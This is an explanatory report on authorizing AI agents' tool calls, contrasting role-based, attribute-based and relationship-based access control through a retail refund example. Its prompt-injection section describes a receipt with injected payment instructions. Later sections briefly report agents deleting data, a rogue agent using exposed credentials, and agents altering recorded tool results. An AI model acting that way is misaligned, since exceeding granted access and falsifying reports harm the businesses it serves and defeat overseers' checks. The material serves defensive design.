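# Role-Based Access Control and Instance-Level Authorization for AI Agent Service Accounts

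## Service accounts, roles and agent requests

Access control determines which requests a computer system carries out and which it refuses. Companies built most of their everyday access controls for employees and ordinary programs. Each gets an account, an administrator attaches permissions to it, and the company's systems check those permissions before they act. Companies are now connecting these controls to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as a customer database, an email system or a payment system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools change something in the outside world instead of only looking things up.

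### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A warehouse clerk can log in with a valid password and still have no right to open the payroll. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may likewise hold a valid credential but lack the authority for a particular request.

People mostly authenticate with passwords, while programs send a credential with each request. The simplest kind is an API key, a long secret string. The receiving system checks only that the string is valid, so it cannot distinguish the intended program from a thief with a copy, or detect when the intended program does something its owner never wanted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, raises the same problem with keys that stay valid for months and turn up in configuration files and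 logs. Better credentials expire quickly and require proof that the sender holds the key. They identify the caller more reliably, but they don't show whether the caller is doing what its owner wanted.

### Service accounts and roles

A service account is an account that software, rather than a person, uses to access other systems. An administrator creates it, gives it access, and attaches it to the machine or application that needs it. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that authenticates as a service account can access every resource the account has permission to use. The application has all of this access even when its current task needs only part of it.

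The smallest unit of access is a permission, which covers one kind of operation. Google Cloud's *Roles overview* gives the format as a service, a resource and a verb, so `compute.instances.list` lets its holder list virtual machines. Granting permissions one by one is tedious, so administrators bundle them into named sets called roles. An account that receives a role receives every permission in it. Deciding access by the roles an account holds is called role-based access control (RBAC), which has a formal model.

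A grant in Google Cloud gives an account a role on a resource, for example letting it view the objects in a particular storage folder. Google Cloud checks the permission every time the account tries to do something. The usual advice is to grant only the permissions the account needs, a principle known as least privilege.

Payment systems work in much the same way. Stripe, a payments company, sells access to an interface that programs use to charge cards and issue refunds. Anyone who holds a full secret key can do anything in the account, including make payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* therefore recommends a narrower key, especially for AI agents, whose creator chooses None, Read or Write for each type of resource. This is safer because a key that can only read disputes cannot move money. But Write cannot be divided into smaller permissions. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*,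 a single permission, `charge_write`, covers editing a charge, collecting a payment the customer has already authorized, and cancelling a refund. The options for creating a key also don't include a maximum amount.

### From text to tool call

A language model produces text and nothing else, so something has to turn its text into an operation. That something is the tool call, a structured request from the agent to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the sequence:

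1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model answers with the name of a tool and a set of arguments.
3. The application's own code reads out the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, which either asks for another tool or writes its final answer.

The loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools. At no point does the model run the operation itself. (Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but tools that reach a company's internal systems normally follow the four steps.)

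The application uses the service account at step 3, when it sends the refund to the payment system with the account's key attached, as any other program would. The payment system receives a well-formed, authenticated request but normally nothing about the conversation that led to it, so it cannot compare the refund with what the customer wrote.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a gateway for checking agents' requests, identifies the tool call as the point where text becomes action. Someone or something must then decide whether the operation should run. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that this decision is currently left either to the model's training or to whatever input checks the application's developers happened to write. Surapani and colleagues reject both options and treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must still authorize.

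### Why an agent is unlike a script

Companies have run automation on service accounts for decades, mostly without worrying about how broad the accounts' permissions were. For example, a programmer might write a nightly script that refunds cancelled orders through the payment system, taking the amount from the order record and the card from the payment record. A reviewer can read the script in ten minutes and identify which calls it can make. The script's account may have permission to refund anything to anyone, but the code limits which refunds it issues, so much of the control comes from the code rather than the account's role.

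When an agent uses the same account, the role is unchanged, but the narrow code is gone. The amount and the card now depend on how a model interprets a customer's message. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the difference in terms of control flow, the order in which a program does things. In conventional systems, programmers fix the possible calls in code and keep the controlling logic separate from untrusted data. An agent builds its control flow as it runs, from language that mixes instructions with outside information.

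This makes least privilege hard to apply, because an administrator has to know which permissions an agent needs in order to grant only those. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 request for public comments, Booth, Fisher and two colleagues at NIST (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. In a later post that draws on the replies, NIST expects agents to worsen an old problem with broad role-based access, because they work faster than people and may try several routes to a goal, including some nobody had in mind.

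In practice, agents' roles tend to widen. Microsoft, which sells identity and access products and so has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because the first use looks harmless. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants more access than it intended, and nobody later removes the excess. Microsoft presents this pattern as common but gives no figures. It recommends limiting each role to a single task and having every downstream service recheck the agent's access on each call.

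Narrower roles help, but making them too narrow defeats the purpose of using an agent. A company deploys an agent to handle cases nobody wrote code for, and one confined to a short list of predetermined calls works like a script but costs more to run. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic tension, because the initial grant has to let the agent find things out and still limit what it does next.

### Prompt injection

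Text written by people outside the company often steers an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material in the same context, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information.

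Booth and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are inside something the agent fetches while working. Surapani and colleagues list emails, web pages, documents, support tickets and retrieved memories as carriers of indirect injection. A support agent is exposed to both kinds because its job is to read messages from strangers. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with small print stating that company policy now allows a $1,900 goodwill payment to a particular card. A model may accept this claim, which a human clerk would dismiss.

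An attacker who succeeds this way needs no stolen password or key, because the harmful call comes from the right application, with the right credential, under a role that permits it. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, and think it is a mistake to treat it purely as a machine-learning defect. They assume that a model cannot be relied on to determine what it may do, rather than that it is malicious. This seems the safer starting point for designing the systems around it. It also covers innocent mistakes, since an agent that misreads an order number or misplaces a decimal point can produce the same bad refund without an attacker.

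### The refund example

A hypothetical retailer has an AI support agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. The agent's service account has one role, "refund issuer", which lets it call the payment system's refund function. The payment system accepts any refund up to $10,000.

The retailer's real rules are much tighter. A refund goes only to the card that paid for the order and never exceeds the order's price. The agent may refund up to $200 automatically. A person has to approve refunds above $200 and up to $2,000. No refund above $2,000 goes through, and the day's refunds may not total more than $5,000.

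Suppose a customer paid $89 for order 48213 with a card ending in 4417, and a $64 item in it arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and produces this tool call, in the name-and-input form that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "48213",
    "amount_usd": 64.00,
    "card": "ending 4417",
    "reason": "item arrived damaged"
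  }
}
```

This refund is legitimate because the card matches, the amount is below both the order's price and the $200 threshold, and the retailer has refunded only $1,310 so far that day. The payment system accepts it after checking that the key is valid, the role includes the refund function, and $64 is less than $10,000, none of which is one of the retailer's rules.

| The retailer's rule | What a check would have to compare | Does the role capture it? |
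|---|---|---|
| Refund only to the original card | The card in the call with the card that paid for the order | No |
| Never more than the order's price | The amount with the price on the order record | No |
| Up to $200 automatically | The amount with $200 | No |
| Above $200 and up to $2,000 with approval | The amount with both thresholds, and a record that a person approved | No |
| Nothing above $2,000 | The amount with $2,000 | No |
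| At most $5,000 a day in all | The amount plus the day's earlier refunds with $5,000 | No |

If the amount changes to $9,500 and the card to one ending in 0932 that the customer has never used, the new call breaks the rules on the card, the order's price, the $2,000 maximum and the daily total. The payment system still accepts it. The role check gives the same result as before because the account, role and function have not changed. The payment system's $10,000 ceiling does not block the call either, because it is the same for every caller and is five times the most the retailer would refund on one order.

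Real payment systems can be stricter than the invented one. Stripe's *Create a refund* documents a function that returns money to the card originally charged and raises an error if the caller asks for more than the unrefunded part of the charge. On a system like that, the refund function would enforce the retailer's rule about the card, and more or less the rule about the order's price, whatever role the agent had, because it works from the record of the original charge. The $200 and $2,000 thresholds and the daily total are the retailer's own policy, and a key's permission to write refunds does not include them.

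### A grant and a decision

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between permissions, grants and approvals, all of which people commonly call "permissions". A permission represents one allowed operation. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation that a sensitive operation may go ahead. The retailer has given its agent a permission through a role, but the conditions and approvals exist only in its policy manual.

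*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction in its comparison of access-control methods, listing RBAC as offering no narrowing for an individual request. The gap supports the paper's case for its own proposal, a layer on top of existing methods such as RBAC that could only narrow what they already allow, but the entry is hard to dispute. RBAC still checks every request, but it checks the thousandth refund against the same grant as the first.

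The administrator made that grant for a kind of operation once, before any customer had written in. Instance-level authorization decides each request separately, using its arguments, its target and the circumstances at that moment. The role does not distinguish a $64 refund to the original card from a $9,500 refund to a stranger's card, so only a per-request decision can allow the first and refuse the second.

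## Why a role cannot set conditions on a single request

The limit on what a role can express follows from RBAC's precise definition. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) first formalized RBAC in *Role-Based Access Controls*, for use in companies and civilian government. They objected to systems that let employees pass on access to any file they controlled. Because the files in a hospital or a bank belong to the organization, Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted access to depend on a person's job. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot pass that ability to a nurse.

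Their model has three rules. A person can carry out a transaction only while acting in a role, can act only in authorized roles, and can carry out only the transactions that belong to the role. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) divided the model into a core and optional additions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) merged the competing versions into a draft that led to the US standard of 2004.

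### The access decision as a formula

The core of the 2001 draft has six parts:

- Users, who are people in the draft, although its definition could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".
- Roles, which correspond to jobs in the organization.
- Permissions, each of which pairs an operation with an object, such as "append" with "the savings file".
- The user assignment, a list of which users hold which roles.
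- The permission assignment, a list of which roles contain which permissions.
- Sessions, each of which links one user to the roles that user has switched on.

Sessions let people work with fewer permissions than they hold. Someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor can spend the day with only the cashier role active.

The draft calls its decision function CheckAccess. In words instead of symbols, it reads:

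```
CheckAccess(session, operation, object) = allow
    if and only if there is a role r such that
        r is active in the session, and
        r contains the permission (operation, object)
```

A service account's roles are normally always active, so for an agent the formula reduces to whether any of the account's roles contains the operation-object pair. In the refund example, the operation is `issue_refund` and the object is the retailer's payment account. The role "refund issuer" contains that pair, so the system allows the request.

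### Two refunds, one answer

Suppose the $64 refund and the $9,500 refund compared earlier are for the same order and go to the same card. Under the formula, the system evaluates CheckAccess for each refund with the agent's session, `issue_refund` and the payment account as inputs. Because CheckAccess is a function and these inputs are the same for both refunds, it returns the same value for both, so the system allows both or neither.

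This argument holds for any set of roles with any permissions, so more careful role design cannot help. Role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one, don't help either, because they only add to the roles that the formula covers. The argument assumes that nobody changes the assignments or the active roles between the two requests.

The same reasoning applies to every detail the formula leaves out, including the card, the hour, the total refunded so far that day and the person the agent is working for. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a dataset only for one user and within one workflow, a restriction RBAC cannot express. Surapani and colleagues make a similar complaint about a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity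 of the data.

The third rule in the 1992 version lets a person carry out a transaction *only if* the role includes it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed out that this wording permits further restrictions, such as giving a trainee the supervisor role but access to only some of its transactions. The 2001 draft uses "if and only if", which does not permit them. In either version, the extra restriction has to come from something other than the role.

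One reasonable objection to the proof is that Sandhu and colleagues treat permissions as "uninterpreted symbols", so an administrator could define "refund exactly $64.00" as its own operation. A payment system with a $10,000 ceiling would need a million of these, one for each cent, and the formula could then separate the two refunds. But the agent's tool call contains the function name `issue_refund` and an amount, so other code would have to read the amount and pick the matching operation before the formula could apply. That code would be what distinguishes the refunds by amount. Most practical attempts to get amounts into RBAC run into a version of this problem.

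### A role for every amount band

Writing conditions into roles, such as "refund issuer, up to $200", multiplies the number of roles. Suppose the retailer uses five amount bands and also distinguishes four sales regions, three product lines and two time windows, office hours and nights. A role for every combination makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 roles. One more yes-or-no condition, such as whether the customer has had a refund before, doubles that to 240.

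Administrators call this role explosion. In *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010), Kuhn, Coyne and Weil report that n yes-or-no attributes can require up to 2ⁿ roles, and that large organizations can end up with thousands of roles. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan give the example of a hospital that defines a separate attending-doctor role for each patient.

Even with all 120 roles in place, the amounts would have no effect. The amount is part of neither the operation nor the object, so the "up to $200" and "up to $2,000" roles would contain the same operation and object and permit the same refunds. The retailer could make the regional roles permit different things by giving each region its own payment account, because those roles would then contain different objects.

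Something still has to compare $9,500 with $200 to choose which role to activate. If the model does this, an attacker who can influence the amount can probably influence the choice too. If ordinary code does it, that code is already checking the amount, and the five bands add little beyond a label for the result.

### Splitting the refund function

Another option is to replace the single refund function with two. `refund_small` rejects any amount above $200, `refund_large` accepts up to $2,000, and the agent's role contains only `refund_small`. This enforces the $200 limit, because `refund_small` rejects a $9,500 refund no matter how many times the model calls it.

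It is also close to what the inventors of RBAC, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, had in mind. They noticed that a bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. The teller records deposits and the supervisor records corrections, so the two jobs differ in the program each person runs and the values it writes. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed giving each role its own transactions, each a program tied at design time to particular data. They expected organizations to certify and trust these programs, and noted that access control could then be built into the program itself. A modern permission to write refunds of any size is much broader than such a transaction.

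The role determines which function the agent can call, and the function's code checks whether this particular refund is small enough. So the split relies on instance-level authorization, which now happens inside the function. The retailer has to write and maintain both functions and keep the payment system's own key away from the agent so the agent can't bypass them. The functions must also look up the order to check its card and price. The limit applies to each call separately, so nothing yet prevents fifty refunds of $190. For a company with one or two dangerous operations, this fix is still effective and takes little work, but it becomes awkward when there are many operations or the thresholds keep changing.

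### A permission for every order

The retailer could instead narrow the permission's object. According to Sandhu and colleagues, an RBAC permission can be as specific as a single field of a single record, so "refund order 48213" is a legitimate permission.

An administrator set up the agent's account months before anyone placed order 48213. The 2001 draft treats operations and objects as given by the underlying system, and administrators can link roles only to objects that already exist. To cover individual orders, someone would have to add a permission for each new order and remove it when the return period ended. A retailer with 3,000 orders a day would need 3,000 grants a day, so software would have to issue them. That software would need its own rules for deciding which orders qualify, much like systems that issue permissions for one task at a time.

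Even then, the permission would cover any refund on the order. It would stop the agent from refunding a different customer's purchase, but it would allow both a $64 refund and a $9,500 refund on order 48213.

Fischer, Marino and colleagues (2009) avoid needing so many grants by giving roles parameters. Instead of one role per patient, a hospital would define "attending doctor of *p*", and the system would fill in *p* from the record being accessed. They built this for Java, with a type checker that checks a program against the policy before the program runs. Parameters remove much of the role explosion, but they go beyond plain RBAC because a role's meaning now depends on properties of the data in the request.

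### Separation of duty

In the version of RBAC by Sandhu and colleagues, a constraint accepts or rejects the configuration of users, roles, permissions and sessions. It can make two roles mutually exclusive, cap the number of people in a role, or require one role before another. None of these constraints can enforce a $200 limit on a request, because none of them examines the request's arguments.

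The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which requires two people for a sensitive task so that neither can commit fraud alone. The 2001 draft defines it by a set of roles and a number n, where no user may hold n or more roles from the set. With "refund issuer" and "refund approver" in the set and n equal to 2, the agent's account could not hold both roles. The retailer should want this constraint because it keeps an agent from approving its own refunds, but it cannot express the rule that refunds above $200 need approval.

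A dynamic version lets one person hold both roles but not use them together. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted it to allow an employee to start some payments and authorize others, as long as nobody authorized a payment they had started. They saw that enforcing this would require checking the user's identity as well as their roles. The weaker rule in the 2001 draft only prevents a user from having both roles active in one session, so a clerk could start a payment, switch roles and approve it. Preventing that requires a record of who started each payment, which the formula does not take as an input.

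Sandhu and colleagues called RBAC "not a panacea" and placed control over sequences of operations outside its scope. Their example was a purchase requisition that must pass through several steps. They suggested building such controls on top of RBAC. The retailer's $5,000 daily total also needs a control of this kind, because it depends on earlier refunds.

### Conditions on cloud roles

Large cloud providers have extended their role systems to let administrators attach conditions to grants. A grant might expire on a certain date or cover only resources whose names begin with a certain prefix. Such a condition adds an input to the formula, so the proof no longer applies in general.

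This limitation still applies to any detail the service does not pass on, because a condition can use only the attributes available when the system evaluates it. A storage service, for example, may supply a file's name and the time of the request but nothing about the file's contents. If the refund service never supplies the amount, no condition can refer to it. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* states more generally that the rule language and "the richness of the available attributes" determine what policies an organization can enforce. An administrator who hopes to limit refunds this way should therefore find out which attributes the service exposes before writing any rules.

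### Attribute-based access control

Under NIST's definition, attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying a policy to attributes of the requester, attributes of the object, and environment conditions such as the time or the current threat level. An attribute is a name with a value. For example, a hospital could let every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients, and new hires would get access as soon as their department and job title were on file. NIST describes RBAC as a special case of ABAC in which the role is the only attribute of the requester that counts.

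An ABAC rule for the agent's automatic refunds might look like this:

```
allow issue_refund if
    agent.role = "refund issuer"
    and refund.card = order.card
    and refund.amount <= order.price
    and refund.amount <= 200
```

The $64 refund satisfies all four lines. A $9,500 refund to the original card fails the last two, because the order cost $89. The rule also works for future orders, and changing the threshold means editing one number. NIST's definition of ABAC gives attributes to the requester, object and environment but not to operations, so the rule above treats the proposed refund as an object and the amount as its attribute. XACML, a rule language that NIST considers consistent with ABAC, also allows attributes on the action, which suits an amount better.

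ABAC depends on correct attributes. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system that cannot reliably supply attributes such as purpose or sensitivity will either refuse too many requests or rely on values produced by the model it is supposed to control. In the refund call, the order's card and price can come from the retailer's own database. The `reason` field, "item arrived damaged", comes from the model, so a rule that allowed larger refunds for damaged goods would let the model raise its own refund limit.

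*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* raises a different objection, that ABAC evaluates each access separately and cannot limit the combined effect of many permitted accesses. That is true of ABAC as usually described, but I think a daily cap is still possible if another component keeps a running total and supplies it as an attribute. A rule can then compare that total plus the new refund with $5,000. The main difficulty is then keeping the total correct. The objection is stronger for limits that nobody can reduce to a number, such as how much an agent may infer from combining several documents.

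### Relationship-based access control

Relationship-based access control decides requests from the connections between people and things. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define it with a graph. Each entry in the graph links an object to a user, or to another object, by a named relation, such as "Maria is the owner of document 7". A user gets access if the user belongs to the set that the relation defines for that object:

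```
Check(user, relation, object) = allow
    if and only if user is in Users(object, relation)
```

The system can follow several links in a row. If Maria owns a folder, a policy can make her an owner of every document in it. Google's Zanzibar is a large system of this kind.

Rules based on relationships can cover orders that don't exist yet, so no administrator has to add a permission for each one. When a customer places order 48213, the retailer's software can record links between the order, the customer and the card. The retailer can then allow the agent to refund an order only if the agent is assigned to a support ticket from the customer who placed it. The rule about the original card also depends on a relationship, because the card must be the one that paid for the order.

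Check, however, gives the same answer for two refunds on the same order with different amounts, because its three inputs, like those of CheckAccess, are the same for both. The earlier proof therefore applies almost unchanged. Ibrahim and Li note that traditional relationship-based systems and Zanzibar lack conditions that depend on context. They use OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, which can attach a condition to a link and evaluate it with information supplied at the time of the check. If that information includes the amount, a link can count only for refunds up to $200. Surapani and colleagues note that relationships still cannot express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose.

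| The retailer's rule | ABAC | Relationship-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only to the original card | Yes, with the card on the order record | Yes, as a link between the card and the order |
| Never more than the order's price | Yes, with the price on the order record | Only with a condition on a link |
| Up to $200 automatically | Yes | Only with a condition on a link |
| Above $200 and up to $2,000 with approval | Yes, with a trusted record of the approval | A link can record the approval, but the amounts need a condition |
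| Nothing above $2,000 | Yes | Only with a condition on a link |
| At most $5,000 a day in all | Only if another component supplies the running total | Only with a condition and a running total from elsewhere |

### What roles do well

RBAC still solves an administrative problem that rules over attributes tend to make worse. If 200 clerks each need 30 permissions, granting them directly takes 6,000 entries. With a role it takes 230, one for each clerk and one for each permission. When a clerk leaves, the administrator removes one entry. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) warns that the more user-permission entries an organization manages, the greater the risk that old access remains in place. NIST, which has an interest in the figure, credits its own RBAC research with saving industry $1.1 billion.

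Roles are also easier to review. An auditor can list who holds "refund issuer" and which permissions it contains. Under ABAC, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, working out what one employee can do may require running a large set of rules in exactly the order the system would apply them. In some cases, that makes it impossible to determine a job's risk. An RBAC product may not provide both lists, however. The 2001 draft requires products to list a role's members but makes listing its permissions optional, and many well-accepted products at the time could not list permissions.

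Roles probably save less administrative work for agents than for employees, because an agent's service account may be the only member of its role. For agents, it matters more that roles can remove an operation completely. If no role on the account contains the permission to make payouts, every payout request fails, whatever the amount, the recipient or the story in a customer's message. The formula ignores a request's arguments, so it cannot restrict how an allowed operation is used, but an attacker also cannot find an argument that gets around a missing permission. A missing permission also leaves much less to get wrong than a rule over attributes, which can fail if one attribute is wrong or one comparison has the wrong sign.

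### Roles as the outer bound

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to keep this strength while using attributes, and they distinguish three ways to combine the models. With dynamic roles, software uses attributes such as the time of day to decide which role the user gets. In an attribute-centric system, the role is one attribute among many and no longer stands for a set of permissions, so review gets harder as the attributes multiply. In a role-centric system, roles work as before, and rules based on attributes can only take permissions away.

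In the role-centric version, the user gets only the permissions that are in their active roles and that the rules also permit at that moment. If the agent's role leaves out payouts, a badly written rule cannot add them. Kuhn and colleagues observe that the 1992 model already left room for such further restrictions. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* proposes a layer of the same design, with rules derived from the user's request.

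They illustrate the savings with ten yes-or-no attributes. Four, such as a person's position or office, rarely change, and six, such as the time of day, change often. Using only roles or only rules could require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Putting the four stable attributes into roles and the six changing ones into rules takes at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. This estimate is a little optimistic because it assumes that the same 64 rules suit every role. If each role needed its own version, the total would be 16 × 64 = 1,024 rules. In practice, many rules probably apply to several roles, but an organization should check that before counting on the full saving.

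The retailer's 120 roles shrink in the same way. Region and product line are stable, so they can stay in roles, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 roles. The five amount bands and two time windows move into at most ten rules, and fewer in practice, because a rule can compare numbers without a separate entry for each band.

Requiring a role to contain an operation before any rule can allow it gives up some of ABAC's flexibility, but that seems worthwhile for an agent with access to money. An auditor can read the role and see that the agent can issue refunds but cannot make payouts. The role doesn't include a dollar limit, so to learn how much the agent could refund, the auditor has to read the rules and check that something enforces them.

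## How an agent acting within its permissions causes large losses

The refund agent's role permits a $9,500 refund to a stranger's card, so a thief only has to get the agent to request one. This weakness is usually called the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from an accident in the 1970s, and ordinary programs had it long before AI agents existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also have the compiler write debugging output to a file they named.

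Tymshare kept its billing records in a file called BILL in the SYSX directory. A user who had no authority over that file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters". Tymshare gave it authority over SYSX and the user gave it authority over the user's files, but a request to open a file could not specify which authority applied. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term that now covers any program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

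The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for programs to specify which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who had no capability for BILL could not send output there.

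The refund agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The retailer authorizes it to issue refunds, but the order number and card number may come from a customer, just as the file name BILL came from the compiler's user. The customer is entitled at most to a refund on their own order. When the agent calls `issue_refund`, the payment system checks that the retailer has authorized the agent to issue refunds but does not check what the customer is entitled to.

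Hardy's compiler failed while running its code as written on a name that a user supplied. The failure involved no persuasion, so making a model harder to fool doesn't fully solve the problem. Hardy also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission for SYSX. Likewise, a support agent that only drafts replies can become a confused deputy when an administrator gives it the refund role, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

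Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence trusted results. For example, a customer's message may prompt the refund agent to look up an order but should not determine which card gets the money. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will create many confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy. Semgrep is a security vendor, so it has an interest in the prediction.

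### Three causes of the same request

Suppose the payment system receives a request to refund $9,500 to the card ending in 0932. A thief may have sent it using a copied service account key, or the agent may have sent it because a customer's receipt contained injected instructions or because it mixed up two records. The role check allows the request whatever the cause.

| Cause | What sends the request | Who chooses the amount and card | What ends the problem |
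|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The thief's program | The thief | Replacing the key |
| Injected text | The retailer's agent | The attacker, through the agent | Stopping the agent or removing the text |
| Agent's own mistake | The retailer's agent | Nobody, deliberately | Finding the error in the agent's data, memory or instructions |

Replacing the key stops a thief but not an agent that is following injected text, because the retailer will give the new key to the same agent. Short-lived credentials would have helped against part of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents used exposed login credentials as well as security flaws in that attack, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

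Thieves and attackers who use prompt injection want money, so they will look for the largest amount the payment system accepts and request it repeatedly. A mistake may be small, such as a refund of $640 instead of $64, but it can also cause large losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and another agent that mistakenly deleted the emails of a Meta director who works on AI alignment. An agent that misreads a price format may repeat the error on every order until somebody notices.

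A check on the amount and the card doesn't depend on what caused the request, so it would block the $9,500 refund in all three cases, provided the thief's request also has to pass through it. If the check runs only in the agent's own application, a thief with the key can bypass it by sending requests straight to the payment system.

### The exposure formula

Exposure is the most that can be lost before someone stops the agent. For payments, it is:

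```
exposure = the lesser of
    (a) funds available
    (b) largest accepted amount × requests per minute × minutes until stopped
```

With only the role check in place, the largest refund the retailer's payment system accepts is $10,000. If the agent can send 60 requests a minute and someone stops it after ten minutes, it could refund up to $10,000 × 60 × 10 = $6 million. If the payment account holds only $400,000, the loss is limited to that amount, and the account could be empty after 40 seconds.

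This figure is an upper bound. It assumes that every request is for the maximum amount and succeeds, with none blocked by the payment company's fraud screening. On a system like Stripe's, the largest amount accepted would depend on which orders the agent can access. A daily cap, if it worked, would limit each day's losses to a fixed sum regardless of the number of requests.

An agent can send requests much faster than a clerk. A clerk who takes two minutes per refund sends only five requests in the same ten minutes, so the same role gives an exposure of $50,000, or 1/120 of the agent's. A company that moves a clerk's role to an agent can therefore greatly increase its exposure without changing any permissions.

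When an agent runs unattended, an error can continue for more minutes. An agent that goes wrong at 2 a.m. may keep going until someone arrives at 8. The formula gives $216 million for those six hours, so for almost any retailer the account balance would be the only limit left. The agent's own reports can't be relied on to reveal the problem. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents had altered the recorded results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

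Losses are larger when payments can't be reversed. If the retailer could recover 70% of its bad refunds, each $10,000 request would cost it $3,000, and its total loss would fall from $6 million to $1.8 million. Cryptocurrency transfers have no routine way to recover the money. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or the police.

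The company that supplied the agent may not cover the loss. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the disclosures of five trading platforms that offer AI agents to the public and found that all five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer.

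### Lobstar Wilde's gift to a stranger

The best-documented financial losses come from cryptocurrency, partly because anyone can look up the transfers. These cases show how a single request can go wrong, but not how often ordinary business agents lose money, because a retailer's bad refunds leave no public record.

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. In February 2026, its owner, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it $50,000. He told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged in replies to its posts.

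On February 22, someone asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens. According to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published under the name pashpashpash, an earlier session had crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. In the new session, the agent reread its old conversations and learned that it had been giving tokens away, but not that it already owned millions of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it.

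Pash found no exploit or prompt injection, so this was the agent's own mistake. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) mentions observers who suspected a decimal or interface error instead. Pash's explanation is probably better because it is more detailed and draws on the agent's logs.

Estimates of the loss vary. The agent's post, which ForkLog quotes, put it at "a quarter million dollars", and Finder repeats that figure. Whale Alert gives about $441,788, the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000, and Pash says roughly $450,000. The higher figures are probably more than anyone could have sold the tokens for, because selling 5% of a new token's supply at once would lower its price. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

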